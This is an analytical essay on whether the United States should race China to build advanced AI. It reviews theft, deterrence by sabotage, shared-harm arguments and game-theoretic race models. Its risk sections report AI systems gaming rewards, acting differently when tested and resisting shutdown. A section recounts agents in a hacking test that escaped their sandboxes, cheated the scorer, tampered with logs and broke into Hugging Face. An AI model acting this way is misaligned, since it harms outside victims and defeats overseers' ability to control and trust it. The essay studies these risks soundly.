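Aschenbrenner largely agrees with his critics about theft. He wrote in 2024 that someone could explain the essential recipe for AGI in a one-hour call, and that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period ended in June 2026. Successful espionage leaves little public trace, so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

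Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would probably not raise them to four or five. A thief who copies a model's parameters can skip the training, although running and improving the model still takes chips and skill. Arbel and Tokson add that these models are stored in networked private data centres, which makes them easier to steal than nuclear secrets held in classified facilities.

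Competitors can also catch up without stealing anything. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests it had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods. Arbel and Tokson observed in May 2026 that AI companies were still trading places on the leaderboards every month. Their observation fits poorly with Anthropic's forecast about the models of 2025 and 2026, though the forecast also covered later generations.

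A small lead may not be decisive either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing tend to assume that at some level an AI would dominate any rival even one level below it. But an AI might have to reach level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, in which case a lead of one or two levels would not be enough.

Supporters of racing have two replies. One is to lock down the labs, as Aschenbrenner urges. That would help, but only if it happens before the theft. The other is that an AI improving itself quickly would leave imitators behind, because a model stolen in March might be out of date by June. But Aschenbrenner himself acknowledges that thieves who had copied an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion of their own, and if they were less cautious, they might even overtake the country they stole it from. Dung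 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the faster AI improves itself, the greater the danger that nobody controls it, in which case no country has an advantage.

A rival that could not copy the leader might attack it instead. Sabotage and missile strikes on data centres would both be hard to stop, and a government that expected to be dominated within months would have strong reasons to consider them. The more decisive a lead is, the more a rival will risk to end it, so a stronger case for the first premise weakens the second.

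### Whether the rival would stop

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so he evidently did not think China was already racing. He expected American successes, such as automated software engineers and trillion-dollar computing clusters, to prompt it to start. By his account, American speed would be one cause of the Chinese effort that he wants America to outrun. He could reply that companies would produce those successes for profit even if the US government never spoke of a race.

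Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race, but that if one does, its rival becomes more likely to follow. In 2025 they saw several signs that no real race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has let Nvidia sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government in a desperate race. Alibaba's stated pursuit of superintelligence is evidence for a race, though it does not commit the Chinese government.

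Chinese leaders may reason as Aschenbrenner does. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. A government that believed this would refuse to stop alone, but it would have good reason to accept a mutual halt if it could check that the other side had stopped.

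Aschenbrenner has a good reason for thinking such a treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AGI treaty would gain far more if a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage. But this argument depends on the first premise. If nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, as Fearon argues, a cheat would gain much less and a treaty would be easier to keep.

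It also depends on how well each side could detect cheating. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House collection, notes that advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers. Inspectors could account for how each country used most of its computing power and try to keep the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", acceptably small. He concedes that outsiders probably cannot tell civilian from military computing by looking at a data centre, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Since inspection on this scale does not yet exist, neither side can be sure the other would stop.

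### Comparing defeat with catastrophe

Hegseth's comparison requires judging how bad the rival's victory would be, how much haste reduces its likelihood, and how much haste adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that haste lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5. Haste is then worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If haste instead raises the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points, a Chinese victory would have to be more than half as bad.

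Aschenbrenner thinks it would be very bad if China won the race to superintelligence. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with perfectly obedient robots, use near-perfect lie detectors to find dissenters, and never again face a coup or an uprising. Unlike past dictatorships, this one might never end. He points to China's mass detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong, though he says he does not know what the party intends. The worry about an American dictator applies here too, because an American victory is less of an improvement if a monopoly on superintelligence is dangerous in anyone's hands.

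Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043. That figure doesn't measure how much harm such systems would do, or how much haste would add. In a review the same year, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. People who put the added risk at half a percent and people who put it at 20 percent can accept every other part of the argument and still reach opposite conclusions.

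A supporter of racing might answer that China would take fewer precautions, so an American victory, even a hasty one, would make catastrophe less likely. That is possible, but it needs evidence about both countries' precautions. The argument also assumes that China would keep racing even if America slowed down, since otherwise the safest course would be for both to slow down.

### Racing against one's own interest

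Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, philosophers who later co-wrote the *Triple Risk* paper with Rendall, ask whether racing is good for the country that does it, leaving aside whether an American victory would be better for the world. They grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that a rival is racing or likely to. They also acknowledge that AGI could bring great benefits sooner, that safety researchers learn more from more capable systems, and that an intelligence explosion is possible. They then give three arguments against racing.

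The first is that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, in several largely independent ways:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power.
- Someone could use obedient AI to take over the world.
- A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller shocks could wear societies down until they collapsed.
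- People could hand over control bit by bit to AI systems that each behaved as intended.

Solving the technical problem of alignment removes only the first of these. A country could win the race with a perfectly obedient AGI and still face the rest, some of them years later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry especially about nuclear war. AI could help one side find the other's weapons, autonomous weapons could attack command systems, and commanders might have less time to think.

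Their second argument is that many of the remedies are social. Legislation, treaties and public debate take time, and better machine learning cannot speed them up much. A race also encourages secrecy, so the public knows less about the systems it is supposed to debate.

The third argument concerns safety research. It follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in comparing the capability level a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Tests that show a system has gone beyond the safe level are of little use if the developer will not stop, and racing makes stopping harder. Racing also gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long. More capable AI may help them work faster, but competition pushes companies to use it to build even more capable AI.

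Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign each outcome a payoff to show how these points change the decision. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races (each) | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 / 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 / 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 / 0 | 1 |
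| With the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 / 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The bottom row is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained but races if it expects the other to race.

Their case is weaker in the intermediate steps than they suggest. With the dangers included, racing still scores higher than restraint, by 4 to 3 against a restrained rival and 1 to 0 against a racing one, so on these numbers the three arguments do not change a selfish government's best choice. In the third row, racing and restraint are equally good against a restrained rival, and racing is still better against a racing one. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only in the last row, where cooperation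 raises its value to 5, and they do not estimate how likely that cooperation is.

The paper could have made a stronger case for restraint. It counts the dangers only when both countries race, although a country racing alone can also lose control of its AI. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 4, each country in the second row would already do best by holding back when the other does. The paper also mentions in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a country could be better off holding back even if its rival races.

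They consider deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing. Under one form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction, states would threaten to sabotage or even bomb any project that tried to build superintelligence. This might allow more time for safety work. But a government could fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous system was being trained there, and better algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They are undecided about this kind of deterrence but much more confident about cooperation, which could include joint safety research, agreed tests, inspections and heavy sanctions for cheating.

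They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. If a government plans on that assumption, racing still scores higher than not racing in their final table, by 1 to 0.

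## The argument that hasty deployment harms everyone

In their payoff tables, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put everything a country stands to lose from a race into a single number. That number leaves out who harms whom, which matters a great deal for the claim that haste harms everyone. Written out, the shared-cost argument has four steps:

1. Countries that race deploy powerful AI before anyone has tested and secured it properly.
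2. Some of these systems do serious harm that more time would have prevented.
3. The harm reaches every country, including the one that deployed first.
4. For each country, the harm outweighs whatever it gained from the speed.

A harm that affects everyone does not necessarily give each party enough reason to stop causing it. Traffic fumes harm everyone in a city, including drivers, yet most drivers would still rather have a car. Critics of the race often stop after the third step and do not address this problem.

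Hasty deployment can do harm in three ways. A country's AI systems can harm its own people. They can also harm the rival or countries with no part in the race. Finally, the rival can respond to the deployment in harmful ways, such as skipping its own safety tests, sabotaging a data centre or starting a war.

Each form of the argument rests on different premises. Self-harm requires only that a country release a harmful system before finding out that it is harmful. This can happen whatever the rival plans to do, and the rival may lose nothing. Spillovers require some way for harm to cross borders, such as criminals abroad getting hold of the system. The country that deployed it may still escape the damage. Harm from a rival's response requires that the rival notice the deployment, feel threatened and be able to do something harmful in return.

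Hasty deployment harms all parties only under particular conditions. Both countries might rush and each harm itself. One country might create a danger that spreads across borders and harms both, as an engineered virus would. Or the response to one country's deployment might ruin both, as a nuclear war would.

Even if haste harms both countries, whether both lose overall depends on the size of the harms and benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that haste brings the leading country 10 units of benefit and 4 of self-inflicted harm. Spillovers do the rival 3 units of harm, and the rival's response does 5 to each country. The leader still gains 1 overall, while the rival loses 8. If the leader's self-inflicted harm were 6 instead of 4, it would lose 1, and both countries would be worse off.

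### Beating China to social media

Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has made the best-known case that a country can harm itself by rushing to deploy a technology. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, he told Ian Bremmer in October 2025 that America "beat China to social media" and that "it made us radically weaker".

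Harris was replying to the claim that America cannot restrict AI without losing to China. He thinks a country whose chatbots feed people's delusions, or do children's homework so that they never learn to think, will be weaker in the long run, even if it built the better model. His organisation gave expert advice in three cases where chatbots allegedly encouraged young people towards suicide or self-harm. He thinks the real competition is over who applies and governs the technology better. He would use AI in manufacturing, medicine and particular sciences, and make companies liable for the harm their products do.

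Harris's comparison with social media shows that being first can be worth little, but it is weaker evidence that being first does harm. China came later to social media and has huge platforms of its own, and Americans spend hours on TikTok, which a Chinese company created. Which country had the product first probably mattered less than how people used it and under what rules. Harris also leaves out the money and influence that American companies gained, and researchers still dispute how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media caused.

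Like Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, he sees a race mainly among American companies, and his explanation of the haste has little to do with China. He says companies release impressive models to attract users, show the user numbers to investors, spend the investment on chips and engineers, and then train the next model.

The comparison fits commercial products best. A company could test a companion chatbot for another six months without China's agreement, and the country would give up very little. But nobody expected the country that lost at social media to fall under the winner's rule. Supporters of racing expect something like that from superintelligence, so they could accept everything Harris says about chatbots and still want to build superintelligence first.

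### Dangers that spread

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes a broader case that includes people misusing AI. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that countries become less secure when they drop their safeguards to get ahead. In the near term, he worries about hacking and mass-produced disinformation. In the medium term, he thinks AI models could guide groups with modest means through making biological weapons, which used to require a state laboratory. In the long term, he warns, countries could deploy AGI that they cannot control.

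According to this argument, hasty deployment harms everyone because AI abilities spread between countries. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If abilities spread that quickly, a dangerous ability will not stay in the country that developed it, and other countries will also face the consequences of the skipped safeguards.

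Biological weapons are a good example of shared harm. An infectious disease made by a small group with the help of an American model could kill people in Ohio as easily as in Sichuan. Safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA would protect people in both countries. Disinformation is a weaker example, because a government that censors its internet may suffer less from it than an open society does, and may even welcome it. Abiri overstates his case when he says that racing "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable AGI. Racing may make that more likely, but people disagree about how much.

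### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: a rival could overtake it, it could end up in a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. Whoever takes the fewest precautions may win, since an unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than a safe one. A 2020 survey cited in the paper found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

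Being overtaken, however, harms only the country that falls behind. If China overtakes the United States and keeps control of its AI, China gains. Americans who most fear this outcome may well conclude that the United States should develop AI faster. The risk of being overtaken supports the argument that racing harms both countries only while the winner is unknown. For example, suppose each country has an even chance of winning, and victory is worth 10 and defeat −30. Each then expects to lose 10 on average by entering the race, although one of them will win.

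War would be a cost to both. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race could make it more likely:

- With less time to think in a crisis, a government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. Several nuclear powers have given assurances against this, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find it attractive.
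- AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could each believe they would win a war, and one of them might not know that hackers had already disabled its defences.
- A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack while it still could.

Rendall and colleagues have doubts about whether one nuclear power would attack another to stop it from developing superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them starting a war over what looks like harmless computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and signs of an intelligence explosion might alarm a rival as much as Soviet missiles in Cuba alarmed Washington. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where a conflict is already possible.

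The paper recognises an awkward trade-off. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence are unlikely to start a war over it, but also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it. Critics who persuade governments that superintelligence is near and extremely powerful may improve precautions but also raise the risk of war.

AI might also make war less likely. Economic growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources, and AI systems could help monitor arms control agreements or correct leaders' misjudgements. Rendall and colleagues think the overall effect is very hard to predict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried, and they cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models showed tendencies towards nuclear escalation. Those models are now old, so the study is weak evidence of what today's systems would do.

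Unlike earlier arms races, a race to build AI carries the danger that people lose control of the technology itself. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training doesn't prove that a system has the intended goals, because systems with quite different goals can behave alike while someone is checking. Advanced models can often tell when they are being tested, and some adjust their behaviour.

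A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist people who tried to turn it off, even if it hated no one, because continued existence and more resources and power would help it towards almost any goal. It might copy itself over the internet or talk someone into leaving it running. Rendall and colleagues concede that none of this is certain. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define something that is inconceivable by hypothesis, and they answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being improbable.

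A race would leave less time for safety research and make it much harder for rivals to do that research together. When several projects could each release a dangerous system, the least cautious one decides for everyone whether one is released. If ten projects each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging their system safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one made that mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

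An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its makers along with everyone else, so no country gains if its rival loses control. Rendall and colleagues conclude that a country should give its alignment methods away, even to its rival. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because some alignment methods also make an AI system more useful, and so help the rival compete, whereas permissive action links don't make a bomb more destructive.

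Of the three dangers, loss of control best fits the claim that everyone loses, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. It is also unclear how much one country's haste adds to the danger, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that most of the risks already exist if the rival is racing.

### The threat to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes preventing the race through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement it names mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals could respond to a government's bid for sole dominance with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to make the bid. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff, but the sabotage is meant to stop a rival before it has superintelligence, not to punish an attack.

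Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments could carry out the threat. They say that data centres for advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that the best chips depend on a fragile chain of manufacturers. They also think even a country's allies would be alarmed if it let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, since loss of control would threaten the allies too.

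The threat of sabotage may still fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a government loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or has it sabotaged. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the attempt costs 20. If sabotage only destroys the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. If sabotage also does 60 of other damage, for instance to power stations, a chance above 50 percent is enough to deter. Threatening more destructive sabotage therefore deters better, but such sabotage is also more likely to start a war.

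Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government that refused to stop. That government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and rivals could treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intent. But AI companies also have good reason to protect their labs against spies, as Aschenbrenner urges, and it would be hard to tell from abroad whether a lab was guarding against theft or preparing a bid for dominance.

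Another dispute is over when sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, this would take months to years.

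Whatever the speed, it is hard to tell where the line is, or whether Alibaba's month of automated self-improvement would cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness can help, and note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive. But cyberattacks are recognisably hostile, whereas companies automate their research every day for ordinary commercial reasons. A government might not realise that it had crossed a line until it was attacked.

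Hendrycks and Khoja also compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China has hundreds.

They are more persuasive when they say that their critics are really objecting to races to superintelligence in general. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke a panicked attack even if nobody had announced a policy of sabotage. Agreed escalation steps and data centre inspections might make such an attack less likely, and those parts of the proposal would be worth having even if the threat of sabotage deterred nobody.

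### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and each was supposed to stay in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

The trouble had started by May, when agents were already using Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to communicate with one another, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used another, previously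 unknown flaw in the program to leave their sandboxes and get into Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). These figures come from an outside investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt wrote in a summary that the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

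The known victims were outsiders. The agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs, and into an account on another service. Since Hugging Face hosts both Chinese and American models, a worse break-in there could have hurt developers in both countries. The incident is good evidence that harm can spread from one company to others, but it does not show that all countries lost, let alone that they lost more than they had gained from the technology.

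The incident was not a full loss of control either. OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the test in June, but they misjudged when to intervene and chose not to. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident and a security incident report from the UK AI Security Institute for the narrower point that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

The claim that haste caused the break-in is an inference. Some evidence supports it. OpenAI continued the work despite more than two months of warning signs and an explicit alarm. It also wrote afterwards that it needed to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed", which comes close to admitting that capabilities can advance faster than safeguards. But a company in no hurry could also have misread the alarm. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much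 as of security, but this describes what went wrong without explaining why the company missed it. The outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour and did not examine how OpenAI set its schedule.

The test was also meant to make OpenAI's models safer, so more testing before release would not have been enough. The company needed stronger sandboxes and more willingness to stop the test. Haste would be a much better explanation if there were evidence that staff kept the test going to meet a release date. Even that evidence would not connect the break-in to the race with China, since OpenAI also has many American competitors.

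### Harms that fall on one side, and haste that helps

Some harms fall only on the rival. Suppose the US Navy rushes out software that finds Chinese submarines. This makes China less secure and benefits the United States, at least until China responds. A Chinese commander who thinks his submarines are exposed may be quicker to fire in a crisis, which would harm both countries. Without such a response, the argument that hasty deployment harms everyone doesn't apply to the software.

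Cyberweapons can also spread beyond their targets. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, infected computers in many other countries. It did little harm there because its makers had designed it for very specific equipment. A hastily built AI hacking tool might be less selective and harm others besides the rival.

Other harms are confined to the country that deployed the system. If an American hospital rushes to use an untested program for finding tumours, Chinese hospitals can learn from its mistake without suffering the harm themselves. The haste is foolish, but it does not harm everyone, and China may even benefit.

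The argument against hasty deployment is hardest to defend when speed protects people. An AI system that finds flaws in hospital computers lets the hospital repair them before criminals break in. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a developer spends six months testing such a system before release, criminals may by then have a free model that finds the same flaws, and hospitals will have had no time to repair them first.

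The same AI system can be used to attack as well as defend. Developers can give it to hospitals and software companies before the public, so that defenders can use it before attackers do. This requires secure storage and some vetting of users, which a rushing company is likely to neglect. Rendall and colleagues note that several writers want to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders, but say more research is needed on whether and how this could be done. Caution can therefore mean releasing some systems quickly to a few people, so not every fast deployment is hasty.

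### The cost of delay

Delay would also harm people, because more would die of diseases that AI might help to cure and poor countries would stay poor for longer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade unless countries agree to slow down. If they are right, one year of delay would postpone about ten years of progress at the old pace. This objection has the same form as the argument that hasty deployment harms everyone, since the losses from waiting would also fall on every country.

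A common reply is that delay only postpones the benefits of AI, while a catastrophe can't be undone. That is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay never receive those benefits, so it makes sense to compare the number of deaths from delay with the number a catastrophe could cause.

Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. If it would kill 100 million people, the minimum that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as a catastrophe, the delay has to lower the risk by more than 6 percentage points. A person who worries about extinction can therefore accept a generous estimate of AI's benefits and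 still favour waiting, but the objection that delay loses lives is much stronger for smaller disasters.

The calculation assumes that somebody uses the year well. If companies carry on with the same work behind closed doors, the 6 million lives are lost for no benefit. The calculation also assumes that the delay ends, which people who distrust regulators may reasonably doubt.

Harris would speed up AI in medicine and manufacturing while holding back products for the general public. This separation works for a program that reads medical scans, but less well for a general system whose skill at biology could help with both vaccines and weapons. If the most dangerous systems also turn out to be the most useful, critics of rapid deployment will have to accept that delaying them will also lead to deaths.

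### The systems for which the argument holds

The argument is strongest for AI whose failure, theft or misuse could do irreversible harm in every country, provided that more time would make such harm much less likely. A model that could help a small group start a pandemic fits this description, even if superintelligence is never built. Superintelligence also fits if there is a substantial chance that nobody could control it. Even a perfectly controllable superintelligence might fit, because a rival that expected to be permanently dominated might start a nuclear war to prevent it.

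Hacking agents are a borderline case for this argument. They can easily operate across national borders, just as OpenAI's agents moved from one company's network into another's, but so far people have been able to repair most of the damage, and the same skills help defenders. A short delay to improve containment seems well worthwhile, though a long one may not be.

The claim that hasty deployment harms everyone is usually false for hospital software, factory robots and most consumer chatbots. Developers often have good reasons to test these products longer, but those are the ordinary reasons for testing a medicine or a car, and they would apply just as much if China had no AI industry.

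## When racing is rational: the game models

A country can know that a race will leave it worse off and still have good reason to join. If it slows down alone, it gives up much of its chance of coming first and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds in haste. People often summarize this argument as "if we don't build it, they will". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the argument but notes that it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

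Whether the argument is right depends on how much a country gains by racing alone and how much the added danger harms it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare the two. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would want to change only its own.

### How the size of the shared cost changes the game

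*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, with less attention to risk. One of them will get AGI first. Their chances are even if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, it is more likely to win. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the added risk of misuse, war or loss of control.

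Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of coming first. Two careful countries can each expect 60, the average of 100 and 20. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80 minus the shared cost, while its careful rival can expect 40 minus the shared cost. If the shared cost is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

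| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| United States accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

In a prisoner's dilemma model of the race, if China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 70 by accelerating and 60 by being careful. If China accelerates, the United States gets 50 by accelerating and 30 by being careful. China faces the same payoffs, so each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful.

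If the shared cost is 30, the payoffs change:

| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| United States accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The United States now loses 10 by accelerating if China is careful. But if it expects China to accelerate, it still prefers to accelerate, which yields 30 instead of 10. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and which one the countries end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

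The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared harm is less than the expected gain from accelerating alone, and a trust dilemma when it is greater. In this example, accelerating alone adds 25 percentage points to the chance of coming first, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the threshold is 20 (25% of 80).

A country in this game should accelerate if it expects its rival to, however large the potential harm. One hasty country exposes both to the full harm, so the other gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty countries might be more dangerous than one. In that case, a country could reduce the danger by slowing down alone, which might be worthwhile if the potential harm were large enough.

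### How teams trade safety for speed

In the RAND game, countries are either careful or hasty. The earlier *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats caution as a matter of degree. Most later work starts from its model, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

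A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is high, capability usually decides the race. If the maximum is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

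Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1 and no idea how capable either of them is. If both start perfectly safe, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. It also accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster if it wins, but it wins only about half the time, so the cut is worthwhile. Further cuts are worthwhile for both teams until their safety reaches 0.5. Each team then still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50 percent.

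Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if the maximum capability is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

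More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is generally safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they then have no close rival to react to. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses a safety of 0.3. However, if skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

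### What rivals learn about each other

Later work suggests that learning about a rival can make a race either more or less dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to introduce a powerful military technology which could cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them and harder when they discover they are close. The argument that governments should keep their progress secret and refuse inspections therefore looks too broad, because it assumes that knowledge always makes races more dangerous.

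*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) concludes that, on balance, making capabilities public reduces the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a competitor can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is close to that exception when enmity is high, because even the smallest lead guarantees victory. So openness about progress is probably useful unless governments believe that a lead of a few weeks would decide the race, which is close to what supporters of the dominance doctrine believe.

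Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. If so, telling officials that every month counts could make them less careful even if their view of the rival stayed the same.

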